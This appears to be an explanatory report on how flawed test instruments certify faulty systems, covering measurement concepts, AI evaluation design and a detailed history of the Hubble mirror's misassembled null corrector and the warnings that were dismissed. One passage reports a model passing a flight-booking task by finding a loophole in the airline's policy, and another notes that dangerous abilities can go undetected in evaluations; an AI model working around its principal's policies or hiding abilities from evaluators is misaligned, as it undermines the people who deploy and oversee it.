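# Test instruments that certified faulty systems, from the Hubble mirror and Mars Polar Lander to AI evaluations

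## What a test result shows, and how the test itself can be wrong

A parcel depot accepts nothing heavier than 20 kg, but its scale reads 2 kg light. A 21 kg parcel therefore shows as 19 kg and goes onto the van. If the clerk has doubts and weighs it again on the same scale, it shows 19 kg again, so repeated weighing only makes the clerk more confident in the wrong weight.

Engineers have the same problem with more expensive equipment, and so do people who test artificial intelligence. They accept a telescope or a language model because it did well on a test. But whoever built the test could have put a part in the wrong place or started from a wrong assumption, and then a faulty system can pass with an excellent score.

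### Requirements, instruments and wrong verdicts

Metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms for what a test result shows. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) to deciding whether an item is acceptable, contains many of them. A requirement is a stated need, usually a range of permitted values for some property. For example, a sample of industrial waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. The tester measures the property, compares the result with the requirement and decides what to do next. The tester can't observe the true value, so the decision is based on the measured one.

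A test instrument is anything that produces a reading people rely on to accept a system. The term covers the depot's scale, the wiring between a sensor and a recorder, a simulator that replaces a missing part, a set of exam questions, and the program that marks the answers.

A test can give the wrong verdict in two ways. A false pass accepts an item that does not meet its requirement, and a false alarm rejects one that does. OIML calls the chance of a false pass "consumer's risk", because the buyer ends up with the bad item, and the chance of a false alarm "producer's risk", because the maker loses the good one. False alarms get more attention because they annoy someone who has a reason to argue and ask for a recheck, while everyone present is happy with a false pass.

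Testers can trade one risk against the other by moving the acceptance limit. A depot that worries about small wobbles in its scale might refuse anything that reads above 19.5 kg, which leaves a margin of half a kilogram (OIML's term is "guard band"). That stops a 20.2 kg parcel that happens to read 19.9, but not the 21 kg parcel, which still reads 19. A margin helps only if it is about as wide as the error, and nobody sets a 2 kg margin for an error they don't know about. OIML's calculations assume that the user has already corrected for "all recognized significant systematic effects". They leave out any error that nobody has recognised, so the calculated risk of a false pass comes out too low.

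### Calibration, precision and accuracy

The usual way to find such an error is calibration, which means checking the instrument against something whose true value is known by other means. In OIML's example, a grocery scale has to show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams when a standard 1 kg weight is on it. In the international vocabulary of metrology, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) formally defines calibration as a two-step process. The tester first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to the known values of the standards, then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. JCGM warns against confusing calibration with adjustment, which changes the instrument itself.

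The standard weight also needs checking against a more accurate weight, which must itself have been checked against a better one. A documented, unbroken chain of such comparisons makes a result "traceable". JCGM notes that traceability does not ensure "an absence of mistakes", though people tend to treat the word as a guarantee. For example, a technician can put a weight with complete paperwork on the wrong scale.

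Calibration matters so much because the depot's scale looks like a good one. It has high precision, which means that its readings agree with each other. What it lacks is accuracy, the agreement of a reading with the truth. (JCGM keeps a further word, "trueness", for how close the average of endlessly many readings would come to the reference value. Strictly, trueness is what the depot's scale lacks, but the everyday word will do.)

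Any reading is the sum of the true weight, a systematic error that stays the same from one weighing to the next, and a random error that changes each time. If the clerk weighs the 21 kg parcel several times and takes the average, the random errors partly cancel, and the uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of weighings. If the random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, that uncertainty is 0.05 kg after four weighings and 0.01 kg after a hundred. The systematic error of 2 kg is in every reading, so averaging doesn't reduce it. After a hundred weighings the depot can report 19.00 kg, give or take 0.02 kg, and be wrong by a hundred times that margin.

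More weighings would not help either. A good scale with a 19 kg parcel on it would give exactly the same readings as a scale that reads 2 kg light with a 21 kg parcel on it, however many times the clerk repeated the weighing. Repeated readings can show how much the results vary, but not whether the scale is off. The clerk will still feel more certain, because the numbers keep agreeing.

### Independent tests and common-mode errors

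To tell which explanation is right, the depot needs an independent test, one whose errors would have a different source from those of the first test or the design. Using a different person or building, which people often take to be independence, protects only against errors that come from the person or the building. A second clerk reading the same scale can catch a misread display but little else. If the technician set a second scale with the same bad weight, it will repeat the first scale's error.

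A bathroom scale accurate to half a kilogram is a worse instrument than the depot's, but it would reveal the depot's fault in ten seconds. The fault is a gross error, meaning one many times larger than the tolerance, and a rough check can catch such errors without being as precise as the main instrument.

The hardest case is a common-mode error, in which one mistake or assumption makes both the system and its test wrong in the same direction, so that they agree. Imagine a mill that fills sacks to 20 kg. A technician sets the filling machine with a weight stamped "20 kg" that really has a mass of 22 kg, and an inspector sets the check scale with the same weight. Every sack now holds 22 kg and every check shows 20. The two machines agree because they were set with the same bad weight, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the sacks hold 20 kg, even though it looks like confirmation from separate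 sources. The value of such agreement depends far more on the chance of a shared mistake than on the precision of either machine.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation, a test of an AI model, is also a test instrument. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes evaluations with benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring) as "a common measurement instrument", but says that consistent practices for using them "are only beginning to emerge".

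The instrument has four parts, of which the tasks are the most visible. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, such as a bug to fix. The model works on the task in an environment, which for a quiz question is little more than a text prompt. For an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, the environment may contain files, programs and a database. The guide distinguishes what the agent reports from how it leaves the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the test should check whether the database contains a reservation.

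The grader decides whether the model's output passes. It can be a program, a person or another AI model. Programs are fast and repeatable but may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. An AI grader handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary between runs. Anthropic advises calibrating AI graders against human graders, who are slow and expensive.

The last element is the threshold, the score that counts as a pass. Whether a model reaches it depends on what the evaluators count. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. With a threshold of 90%, the model passes under the first rule and fails under the second. The first rule suits a tool whose user can pick the best of several drafts, and the second suits a customer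 service agent that has to get it right every time. Applying the first rule to the customer service agent would produce a false pass even if the tasks and the grader had no faults.

In this report, an evaluation certifies a model when somebody treats the score as sufficient grounds to release the model, buy it or call it safe. That person infers that the model meets the requirement because its score cleared the threshold. This inference holds only if the tasks resemble the real use, the test environment worked, the grader judged correctly and the threshold was set correctly.

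A test result can be called a false alarm only if somebody has stated what the system was required to do. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which one of its older models, Claude Opus 4.5, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed the model, although Anthropic considers the result better for the customer. For the customer, that failure was a false alarm, but an airline that wants its policy enforced might think the grader was right.

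In some tests, a low score counts as a pass. When evaluators check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, for example, a low score is the reassuring result. But Anthropic warns that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually at fault. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, found a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looks in one particular place, so a correct script saved elsewhere can fail. In a test of usefulness, such a zero is a false alarm that somebody will probably complain about, but in a test for dangerous abilities it is a false pass. Poor prompting can have the same effect. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cautions that evaluators may underestimate abilities that a model has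 but does not show under default settings.

Calibrating such an instrument is hard because reasoning ability has no reference standard, as mass does. The nearest substitute is careful human judgement. The Network, which joins nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check the grader for bias and to compare automated scores with human ones on a representative sample. Anthropic adds a simpler check, a reference solution, which is an answer already known to work that every grader should pass. This exposes a grader that fails good work, but evaluators also need answers they know to be bad to find out whether it passes bad work.

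Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, considers what would justify reading a model's 430 correct answers out of 500 as "strong reasoning ability". If the questions are a random sample, the score is 86%, give or take about 3 percentage points. With 5,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about 1 point. The chapter argues that larger question pools and tighter margins reduce the error in estimating performance on that kind of question, but don't show whether the score carries over to other wordings, other formats or real use. A separate NIST publication uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can state a score's uncertainty more precisely. That precision is useful, but it would not correct a wrong answer key, just as averaging the depot's hundred weighings does not recover the missing 2 kg.

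### No test, an ignored test and a wrong test

When a faulty system reaches its users, people tend to conclude that nobody tested it properly. That can mean several things. The depot may have no scale. It may have an accurate scale that shows 21 kg, and a clerk who accepts the parcel anyway because the van is late. Or it may have the scale that reads 2 kg light, and a clerk who follows the procedure correctly.

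These call for different remedies. A depot without a scale should buy one, and a depot that ignores its scale has a management problem. If the scale is wrong, the obvious response, weighing more parcels more often, makes things worse because people become more confident in readings that are still wrong. This report is about the last case, in which the test itself is wrong.

Projects that relied on a faulty test instrument often ignored a sound test as well. A correct instrument will disagree with a faulty one. According to JCGM, when measurements of something that should be constant are inconsistent, either a measurement was incorrect or the thing itself changed. The disagreement alone does not show which instrument is wrong, and people naturally trust the one that cost more and that everyone already relies on. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) describes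 all three failures in a single project. The mirror's makers planned no independent test, relied on a wrongly assembled instrument, and discounted two sound warnings as "themselves flawed".

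## The Hubble mirror: how a misplaced lens set the wrong shape

NASA built the Hubble Space Telescope with the European Space Agency (ESA) and launched it on 24 April 1990. Perkin-Elmer, an optical company in Connecticut, had made the main mirror, a glass disc 2.4 metres across, between 1978 and 1981. As they polished the mirror, opticians tested it through a null corrector, a set of small optical parts. Hubble's makers had assembled the null corrector wrongly, leaving one lens 1.3 mm out of place. The opticians polished the mirror until it very closely matched the shape that instrument indicated.

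### Why the mirror needed a null corrector

A spherical mirror is easy to test. If an optician puts a point of light at the centre of the sphere, every ray strikes the surface head-on and returns the way it came. An interferometer combines the returning light with a reference beam from the same laser. The two beams brighten each other where their waves are in step and cancel where they are not, which produces stripes called fringes. Opticians tilt one beam slightly so that a perfect mirror gives straight, evenly spaced fringes and any bump or hollow bends them. In the tests of Hubble's main mirror, a bend of one fringe meant a height error of half a wavelength of red laser light, or 0.316 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre).

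Unfortunately, a spherical mirror makes a poor telescope. Light that strikes near its rim comes to a focus closer to the mirror than light that strikes near its centre. This fault, spherical aberration, blurs the image, and refocusing can't remove it. Telescope makers therefore use aspheric mirrors, which depart from the sphere. At a distance r from the axis, the surface of such a mirror stands above its centre by very nearly

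z = r²/(2R) + (1 + K) r⁴/(8R³)

where R is the radius of curvature at the centre and K, the conic constant, sets the type of curve. A sphere has K = 0 and a parabola has K = −1. Below −1 the curve is a hyperbola, which is flatter still towards the rim. An appendix to NASA's failure report lists Hubble's design values as R = 11.04 m and K = −1.0022985, with a working radius of 1.2 m.

With those values, the mirror's rim should lie about 0.19 mm lower than the rim of a sphere with the same R. At 0.316 µm per fringe, a perfectly made mirror would show about 600 fringes of bending in the simple test. Refocusing would remove many of them, but nobody could pick out an error of a hundredth of a wavelength among those that remained.

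A null corrector gets round this by distorting the test light so that its waves match the shape of the intended mirror. The waves then meet a correct mirror head-on at every point and return as if from a sphere. The optician only has to polish wherever the fringes bend, until they are straight. But straight fringes show only that the mirror fits the waves coming out of the corrector, so if those waves have the wrong shape, a mirror that passes the test does too.

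### Mirrors instead of lenses

Earlier telescope makers had used refractive null correctors, which are made only of lenses. Perkin-Elmer built one too and used it in the early stages to bring the mirror within about one wavelength rms (root mean square, a kind of average over the whole surface) of its intended shape. For the final polish, the company wanted an instrument accurate to 0.01 wavelength and concluded that lenses alone would not be precise enough. It is also impossible to remeasure the gaps inside an all-lens corrector after assembly.

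The company designed a reflective null corrector with two spherical mirrors and a small field lens. Engineers could calculate the shape of its light waves from the dimensions of the three parts, the type of glass and the gaps between the parts. The gaps had to be correct to 10 µm. Openings in the sides of the housing gave access to the parts, so in principle they could check the gaps at any time. According to NASA, this new design helped Perkin-Elmer win the contract.

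Perkin-Elmer planned to certify the corrector by measuring its parts. *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by Rodney, NASA's head of safety and quality, quotes the company's reason that "null correctors in general cannot be tested as functional units". If that was true, the whole project depended on getting three parts and a few distances right.

Later work showed that a corrector can be tested as a unit. Burge, in *Certification of null correctors for primary mirrors*, describes a computer-generated hologram that reflects light as a perfect mirror would. Opticians look at the hologram through the corrector, and if the two agree, both are probably right. Burge tested three correctors for 3.5-metre mirrors this way and found the conic constants of two of them correct to within 78 parts per million. Hubble's conic constant was off by more than 11,000 parts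 per million.

### How the lens ended up 1.3 mm out

Perkin-Elmer already had a reflective null corrector, which it had built for a 1.5-metre demonstration mirror. To adapt it for Hubble, the engineers made a new field lens and changed the spacing between the parts. They set the spacing with three metering rods, which are very accurate rulers without markings. The rods were made of Invar, a metal that hardly expands when it warms up.

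The relevant rod was about 58 cm long and had to reach from the field lens to the centre of curvature of the corrector's lower mirror. That centre is a point in empty air, so the engineers could not push the rod up against anything. Instead, they focused an interferometer's beam on the rod's rounded, polished end. When the rod was in the right place, the light reflected straight back and produced fringes.

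The beam had to hit the middle of the rod's end, so Perkin-Elmer fitted a cap over the end with a small hole in the centre. The top of the cap had a nonreflecting coating, so light that missed the hole should not have reflected back. But some of the coating beside the hole had broken away, exposing the shiny surface underneath.

The operator, who was looking for a reflection, seems to have focused the beam on that shiny patch. The top of the cap stood about 1.3 mm above the end of the rod, so when the cap was at the height meant for the end of the rod, the rod was about 1.3 mm too low.

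Next, the engineers had to bring the field lens to the other end of the rod, but the adjusting screws could not move it far enough, so they put spacers between the lens and the plate that held the lower mirror. The lens ended up about 1.3 mm too far from that mirror, 130 times the permitted error. The engineers also failed to lock the adjustment in place afterwards, as the procedure required.

Perkin-Elmer could not repeat the measurement later, although the design was supposed to allow it. On the 1.5-metre project, the rods had fitted inside the finished instrument. Hubble's corrector needed a longer rod, which Perkin-Elmer made in one piece, so it would fit only if someone removed the lens or the interferometer. A two-section rod would have avoided the problem.

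Rodney found laboratory notes showing that the engineers worked hard to check and cross-check their measurements during the final assembly, so the error doesn't mean they were careless in general. But if they rechecked this distance with the same rod and chipped cap, they could easily have got the same wrong answer.

The 1.3 mm error was measured, but the account of the cap's role is a reconstruction by the board of investigation that NASA appointed in July 1990 under Lew Allen, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In NASA's report, the board calls the cause of the spacing error "a matter of conjecture" because it could not find the records needed to settle it. The corrector counted as standard test equipment, and the contract did not require Perkin-Elmer to keep records for it. A NASA representative remembered approving a review of the spacers, but that paperwork was also missing.

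Still, the evidence for the reconstruction is good. The cap survived, with visible damage to its coating. In September 1990 engineers at the same plant, by then called Hughes Danbury Optical Systems, noticed that focusing on the cap instead of the rod would shift the rod by almost exactly the error they had measured in the lens's position. The board then had the procedure repeated in the laboratory with the original equipment and found this mistake "quite easy, even probable".

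### An excellent match to the wrong shape

Perkin-Elmer did the final polishing at Danbury. For each test, the mirror lay on 128 supports that simulated weightlessness, with the null corrector some 10 metres above it. A computer turned photographs of the fringes into a map of the surface, a polishing machine wore down the high spots, and the opticians tested the mirror again. Rodney notes that Perkin-Elmer used the same corrector to produce the data for the polishing machine and to judge whether the finished mirror was acceptable.

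The misplaced lens made the template slightly too flat towards the rim. If the mirror had had the correct shape at any point during polishing, the test would have shown bent fringes, and the opticians would have kept polishing until the shape was wrong.

In the last test, in February 1982, the fringes were essentially straight. Perkin-Elmer calculated a remaining error of less than 0.014 wave rms, which was better than the contract required. The error relative to the shape NASA had ordered was about 0.4 wave rms, nearly 30 times as large and ten times the tolerance. Two other instruments had shown this error, but Perkin-Elmer had discounted their results.

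Nobody could have detected the error from the score of 0.014 wave rms. Eastman Kodak made a backup mirror for Hubble, tested it with two null correctors of its own, and also got better than 0.014 wave rms. NASA's board had "every reason to believe" that Kodak's mirror was the right shape. Both companies had matched their mirrors to their null correctors about equally well, but only Kodak's null correctors were right.

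Perkin-Elmer measured other properties of the mirror even more finely. *Test And Evaluation Of The Hubble* (Montagnino, 1986), published four years before launch, describes measurements of small surface ripples at a level of 0.002 µm rms. The error at the mirror's rim was already about a thousand times larger.

The size of the rim error follows from the formula for the mirror's surface. Only the second term contains K, so changing K by ΔK moves the surface at radius r by

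ΔK × r⁴/(8R³)

With r = 1.2 m and R = 11.04 m, the factor r⁴/(8R³) is 193 µm. Burrows (1991), in *Hubble Space Telescope optics*, gives the mirror's actual conic constant as −1.0139, with an uncertainty of 0.0005. The design called for −1.0023, so the error is −0.0116 and the rim is about 2.2 µm too low. NASA's report gives the constant as −1.013236, which makes the rim 2.1 µm too low. Both errors are a few hundredths of the width of a human hair.

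A rim error of 2.2 µm, which is several wavelengths, amounts to only 0.4 wave rms because the rms is an average over the whole mirror at the best available focus, and refocusing cancels much of the error. Light crosses the gap twice, on its way to the mirror and back, so the error in the light at the rim is about 4.5 µm, or 7 waves. For spherical aberration over a full disc, the rms is the value at the rim divided by 6√5, which gives 0.53 wave. Hubble's smaller second mirror and its baffle block the middle third of the telescope's diameter, and leaving out that part lowers the figure to 0.42. NASA obtained 0.43 from the cameras in orbit.

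The gaps had to be correct to 10 µm so that any resulting error in the mirror would be harmless. A lens 1.3 mm out of place lowered the rim by 2.2 µm, so by proportion a lens 10 µm out of place would have moved it by about 0.017 µm.

### What went wrong in orbit

At first the operators could blame the poor pictures on other problems. Hubble's solar panels bent whenever the telescope passed between sunlight and the Earth's shadow, which made it hard to point. Its star trackers, which find known stars to steer by, succeeded in only three of their first 16 attempts. The operators tried to sharpen the image by moving the secondary mirror back and forth, then by tilting it and shifting it sideways, but the same kind of blur remained in pictures from both cameras.

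The specification required 70% of a star's light to fall within 0.1 arcsecond of the centre of its image (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In orbit, Hubble spread that 70% over a radius of 0.7 arcsecond, about 49 times the area. According to *Point Spread Function*, a handbook chapter from the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), the share of light within the central 0.1 arcsecond had fallen by a factor of about five. The rest formed a halo several arcseconds wide, which made it hard to measure faint objects near bright ones or in crowded fields. ESA's *History* notes that Hubble still did better than ground-based telescopes in many ways.

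### How the board found the cause

The pattern of the blur pointed to the main mirror. If the secondary mirror had been the wrong shape, stars away from the centre of the view should also have shown a lot of coma, a comet-shaped smear, but the engineers found very little. They still had to explain how a mirror with nearly perfect test results could be wrong.

NASA had the documents and equipment at Danbury impounded. The null corrector was still at the top of its test tower, and nobody had used it since 1982. To see whether it had changed, investigators repeated an old alignment check and compared the fringes with a June 1982 picture from an employee's notebook. The two patterns were almost identical, so any fault the investigators found in 1990 had very probably been there when the opticians tested the mirror.

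The board allowed no test that might disturb the corrector, because this was the best evidence on the ground of the shape of a mirror that was now in orbit. Its engineers had three possible explanations:

- the field lens was in backwards
- the lens was made of the wrong glass
- the parts were the wrong distance apart.

They thought the third "highly unlikely", given how carefully Perkin-Elmer had planned to set the distances. But an inspection showed the lens was the right way round, and its focal length showed the glass was correct. Two spare lenses from the same batch gave the same result.

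The engineers still had to check the spacing. The original rod did not fit inside the assembled instrument, so they shone a parallel beam up through the field lens, used a flat mirror to find where it came to a focus, and measured from there down to the lower mirror. The lens was about 1.3 mm too far from the lower mirror. They then made a lightweight rod and measured the gap directly, and the two results agreed to within 0.1 mm. The other spacings were correct. An error of this size and direction accounted for the blur in Hubble's pictures.

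Being unable to use the old rod was probably lucky. The two new measurements didn't involve the chipped cap, so they could not repeat the error it had caused.

### How the faulty corrector helped to repair the telescope

NASA could not remove the mirror in orbit, but it could correct the light after it left the mirror. In the summer of 1990 Riccardo Giacconi, director of the Space Telescope Science Institute, convened a panel to look for a solution. As Optics & Photonics News' *Engineering the COSTAR* recounts, the panel chose small corrective mirrors whose spherical aberration was equal and opposite to the main mirror's.

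The designers needed to know the error precisely to do that. The board had calculated the mirror's conic constant just to confirm that it had found the cause, and it warned designers not to use the figure for new instruments. If Burrows's value is right, optics based on the board's figure would have left about 6% of the aberration uncorrected.

The preserved corrector was wrong but stable, and the mirror matched it to within 0.014 wave. Engineers could therefore measure the corrector to calculate the shape of the mirror, which they could no longer reach. The University of Arizona's *OPTI 521 synopsis* (2016) cites a paper in which L. Furey and three colleagues did this.

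In *Hubble Space Telescope prescription retrieval*, Redding, Dumont and Yu (1993) estimated the conic constant from images taken in orbit, and their result agreed with the studies of the test equipment. Burrows reports the same agreement and says four major independent methods were consistent with −1.0139. In *Overview of the HST optical systems performance*, Wood and Hinkal (1993) describe how independent review teams measured the aberration throughout the telescope's first year.

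This agreement is far better evidence than the straight fringes of 1982. A mistake in measuring a lens in Danbury would not change an orbiting camera's picture of a star, so the two methods were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

Astronauts installed the correction in two parts in December 1993. One was a new main camera with built-in corrective optics. The other, COSTAR (Corrective Optics Space Telescope Axial Replacement), corrected the light reaching three older instruments and replaced a fourth, the High-Speed Photometer. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prescription Lenses Inserted to Focus Hubble*, put its cost at $50 million.

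COSTAR used two small mirrors for each beam. *COSTAR optics*, by Brown and Ford, explains that the first was a simple sphere that formed an image of the telescope's aperture on the second. Each spot on the second mirror therefore received light from one spot on the main mirror and could cancel the error there. This worked only if the pattern of corrections lined up with the pattern of errors. Burrows calculated that, for the sharpest possible images, the aperture's image had to be aligned with the second mirror to within 1% of its diameter.

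The repair worked. *In-Orbit Performance of the COSTAR-corrected Faint Object Camera* (1994) reports that 85% of a star's light at one blue-green wavelength fell within 0.1 arcsecond, up from 18% before. The camera lost about 20% of its visible light as a result of the correction.

Every instrument that astronauts installed after that had its own correction, so COSTAR was eventually no longer needed. Astronauts brought it back to Earth in 2009, and NASA says it is now on display at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum in Washington. The main mirror is still the wrong shape. According to STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Primer for Cycle 11*, the fine guidance sensors, which help point the telescope, are the only instruments that still work with its uncorrected light.

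## The Hubble warnings: which tests showed the error and why they were dismissed

While Perkin-Elmer was making Hubble's main mirror, two of its test instruments plainly showed the error. Its engineers kept photographs of the results but decided that both instruments were faulty and that the reflective null corrector, the one with the misplaced lens, was right. There were also three weaker clues, but nobody investigated them far enough to find the fault.

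### The inverse null corrector

Perkin-Elmer's inverse null corrector, a small unit with a lens and a concave mirror, sent light back just as a perfect main mirror would. When it sits under a correctly built null corrector, the fringes should be straight. If they bend, one of the two correctors is wrong, since the main mirror isn't part of the test.

Engineers first set up the inverse corrector in the laboratory, before moving the reflective corrector to the tower above the mirror. According to NASA's failure report, the fringes showed several wavelengths of spherical aberration that no adjustment would remove. In the tower, technicians swung the inverse corrector into place at the beginning and end of every test sequence, and the fringes showed the same bent pattern each time.

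Perkin-Elmer blamed spacing errors among the inverse corrector's lenses, and there was some reason to suspect the instrument. Witnesses later mentioned a possible mistake in its dimensions and a possible problem with the glass in one part. Investigators could verify neither story, but in 1990 they found a mistake in the design calculations. Even with that mistake, the instrument was accurate to 0.14 wave rms, about a third of the error seen in the photographs.

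According to Abe Offner, a former Perkin-Elmer employee cited by Rodney, the engineers had meant to use the inverse corrector to calibrate the reflective one. But the technicians used it only to check that the equipment was still aligned. That check required the pattern to stay the same, and it did. Nobody seems to have worked out how large the aberration was.

### The refractive null corrector

The second instrument was the all-lens corrector from the early stages of polishing. Perkin-Elmer used it again in May 1981, a month after polishing ended, to measure the mirror's radius of curvature at the centre. The reflective corrector could not make this measurement because its own mirrors had holes in the middle. Opticians put a small spherical mirror of known curvature into the main mirror's central hole and compared the small mirror's fringes with those from the surrounding glass.

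The photograph from this test covers the whole mirror, and its fringes are visibly curved. The procedure needed straight fringes only near the hole, so the opticians ignored the rest. Several people analysed the photograph in 1990 and found 0.4 wave rms of spherical aberration. According to NASA, the refractive corrector was accurate to 0.02 wave rms, so the aberration was 20 times the corrector's margin of error.

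In 1981, Perkin-Elmer believed that the refractive corrector had some error but had not checked how much. This suspicion was again partly right. Rodney mentions a slight design error, well within the limits the designers had allowed.

By this point Perkin-Elmer had three results to reconcile:

- the mirror matched the reflective corrector
- the inverse corrector did not match the reflective corrector
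- the mirror did not match the refractive corrector.

A single fault in the reflective corrector would explain all the results. For the corrector to be right, the other two instruments both had to be wrong, for separate reasons and by roughly the same amount. The excellent match between the corrector and the mirror did not show which was true, because the opticians had polished the mirror until the two matched.

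Perkin-Elmer distrusted two of the instruments, the inverse corrector and the refractive corrector, and Rodney found that nobody ever tried them together. The designers had intended the inverse corrector to work with either of the others, but it was attached to the base of the reflective corrector. Given their accuracies, the inverse and refractive correctors should have agreed to within about 0.16 wave rms, which would have left the reflective corrector as the only one that disagreed.

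### Three weaker clues

The spacers beside the field lens were the earliest clue. The engineers added them because the adjusting screws had run out of travel, although the design analysis had indicated that the corrector would need few significant changes for Hubble. A part that can't reach its planned position is a reason to check the measurement, particularly when the permitted error is 10 µm. NASA's board thought the spacers should have prompted a formal review and a thorough search for the cause.

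Perkin-Elmer had another chance to catch the error when the mirror moved from its Wilton plant to the one in Danbury. Wilton had tested the mirror with the refractive corrector, and Danbury began testing it with the reflective one. The mirror was still about one wavelength rms from its intended shape, so both instruments would have shown plenty of error. But because both measured the same mirror, any difference between their readings had to come from the instruments or the setup. Staff compared the two sets of fringes at the handover. The mirror appeared to meet the requirements for transfer, and nobody recorded a concern. The board could not establish exactly what data the staff had.

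The last clue came from focus checks on the assembled telescope. Engineers made several, before and after shipping it to Lockheed, which put the whole spacecraft together. The test beam was about 0.36 m wide and covered only a small part of the 2.4 m mirror. The telescope was also lying on its side, so gravity was bending the mirror.

This was a much weaker warning than the curved fringes. On such a small patch, most of the mirror's error looks like a slight change of focus. The formula for the mirror's surface implies that less than about 0.1 wave rms would remain after refocusing. Patches at different distances from the centre would have focused at different points, but the engineers were checking only that the telescope focused where it should. NASA says only that a careful analysis "might have revealed the problem", which seems fair.

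### Why a less precise instrument could still catch the error

Perkin-Elmer had concluded that only the reflective corrector could measure the mirror to 0.01 wave rms. It then assumed that less precise instruments could provide no useful information about the mirror's shape. According to NASA's board, this belief was why the company explained away the contrary readings.

The mistake is to assume that a test must be as accurate to show that a mirror is badly wrong as to confirm that it meets a tight tolerance. Confirmation requires an instrument whose error is smaller than the tolerance, but an instrument can show that a mirror is badly wrong as long as its own error is smaller than the mirror's.

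If an instrument measures an error of x wave rms and its own error is at most u, the real error is at least x − u. That minimum is 0.4 − 0.02, or 0.38 wave rms, for the refractive corrector and 0.4 − 0.14, or 0.26, for the inverse corrector. Both are far above the tolerance of about 0.04. Either instrument was therefore accurate enough to show that something was badly wrong, although the inverse corrector could not show whether the fault was in the reflective corrector or in the inverse corrector itself, which might have been less accurate than stated.

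Even if the inverse corrector had shown no error, the reflective corrector could still have been off by 0.14 wave rms, more than three times the tolerance. Perkin-Elmer was right that the inverse corrector could not certify the mirror's final shape, but that did not justify dismissing a large error when it showed one.

The accuracy figures date from 1990, so the engineers did not have them in 1981. They had reason to doubt the instruments, but nobody had shown that the instruments were off by about as much as the 0.4 wave rms error they were blamed for.

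### What "certified" meant

Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the reflective corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified", and used those labels to decide which readings to believe. NASA's board found no definition of either term and no record that anyone had certified the reflective corrector.

Rodney's account makes the labels look even stranger. Inspectors testified that the refractive corrector had gone through Wilton's standard quality process, and engineering records supported their testimony. Rodney found no quantitative certification for the reflective corrector. A June 1983 company report describes it as certified by measurement of its parts, but by then the mirror had been finished for more than a year. The company's reports also relied on the earlier 1.5-metre project, whose corrector had proper build records, but those records could not show that the parts were correctly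 spaced after engineers moved them for Hubble.

Rodney concluded that neither corrector's paperwork met normal aerospace standards. Confidence in the reflective one may have come from the small group that designed and built it, whose members trusted each other completely. That trust was probably deserved in most respects, but the gap still needed to be measured.

### A locked room and a quality staff outside it

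Some people in Perkin-Elmer's Optical Operations Division thought the contrary readings might mean the mirror was flawed. They raised the matter with the head of metrology and the division manager, and some remained deeply concerned afterwards. NASA's board found no sign that the discussion left the division. The company's best optical scientists had designed the test equipment but had little part in using it. The designer of the reflective and inverse correctors told the board that he had never been in the tower to see them in use.

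The room where engineers assembled the correctors had a cipher lock, and only metrology engineers from Wilton could enter. Rodney reports that Perkin-Elmer's product assurance manager, who oversaw quality and reliability, did not know the reflective corrector was being assembled until it came out. In the test tower, the main job of the company's quality representative was to make sure no loose objects fell on the mirror.

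Management justified the restrictions by citing company secrets and classified defence technology. But the product assurance manager had clearance for both, and Rodney thought the only remaining reason was the delay that inspections might cause. The company also had a quality manager, who said he had protested verbally to management several times. Investigators found no written protest, perhaps partly because the quality staff reported to the project manager, who was also responsible for the schedule.

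NASA had one quality representative to cover two plants working around the clock, and he had no training in optics. His superior told him to leave metrology to the engineers. In April 1981 a representative of the Defense Department's contract inspectors noticed that a procedure for testing the mirror's vertex, its central point, did not require quality staff to help collect or review the data, and he telephoned NASA's representative about it. The photograph with the curved fringes dates from May 1981.

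Inspectors might not have recognised those fringes as a problem, because the test procedures often failed to state what a correct result should look like and most of the inspectors were not optical experts. But even without knowing optics, they could have asked why a precision instrument had unplanned spacers in it, or why nobody had locked its adjusting screws.

The trouble extended to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the project. According to NASA's board, Marshall's apparent philosophy was to settle problems at the lowest possible level and to treat any that surfaced in a review as a sign of bad management. Board member John Mangus compared this with the climate before the 1986 space shuttle Challenger explosion. In both cases, he said, engineers were discouraged from telling their superiors about potential problems (*NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble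 Flaws*, Los Angeles Times).

How much NASA knew is disputed. The board heard testimony that NASA's managers were unaware of the contrary data. In 1993 the American Institute of Physics published a statement by C. Michael Armstrong, chairman of Hughes, which had bought the Danbury business. Armstrong said he understood that NASA "knew everything that Perkin-Elmer knew" about the polishing. He had an interest in saying so, since Hughes was paying part of a settlement. Rodney records that Marshall's engineers examined one set of fringe pictures midway through the work and seemed satisfied, but if those pictures came from the reflective corrector, they would not have shown the error.

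### The simple checks that Perkin-Elmer did not make

In 1981 an internal review team at Perkin-Elmer, led by the assistant program director, recommended almost exactly the tests that were needed. Rodney quotes the team's aim of finding "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector". One suggestion was a Hartmann test, in which opticians cover a mirror with a mask of small holes and check where the light from each hole lands. The test needs no null corrector, so it could not have repeated the corrector's error.

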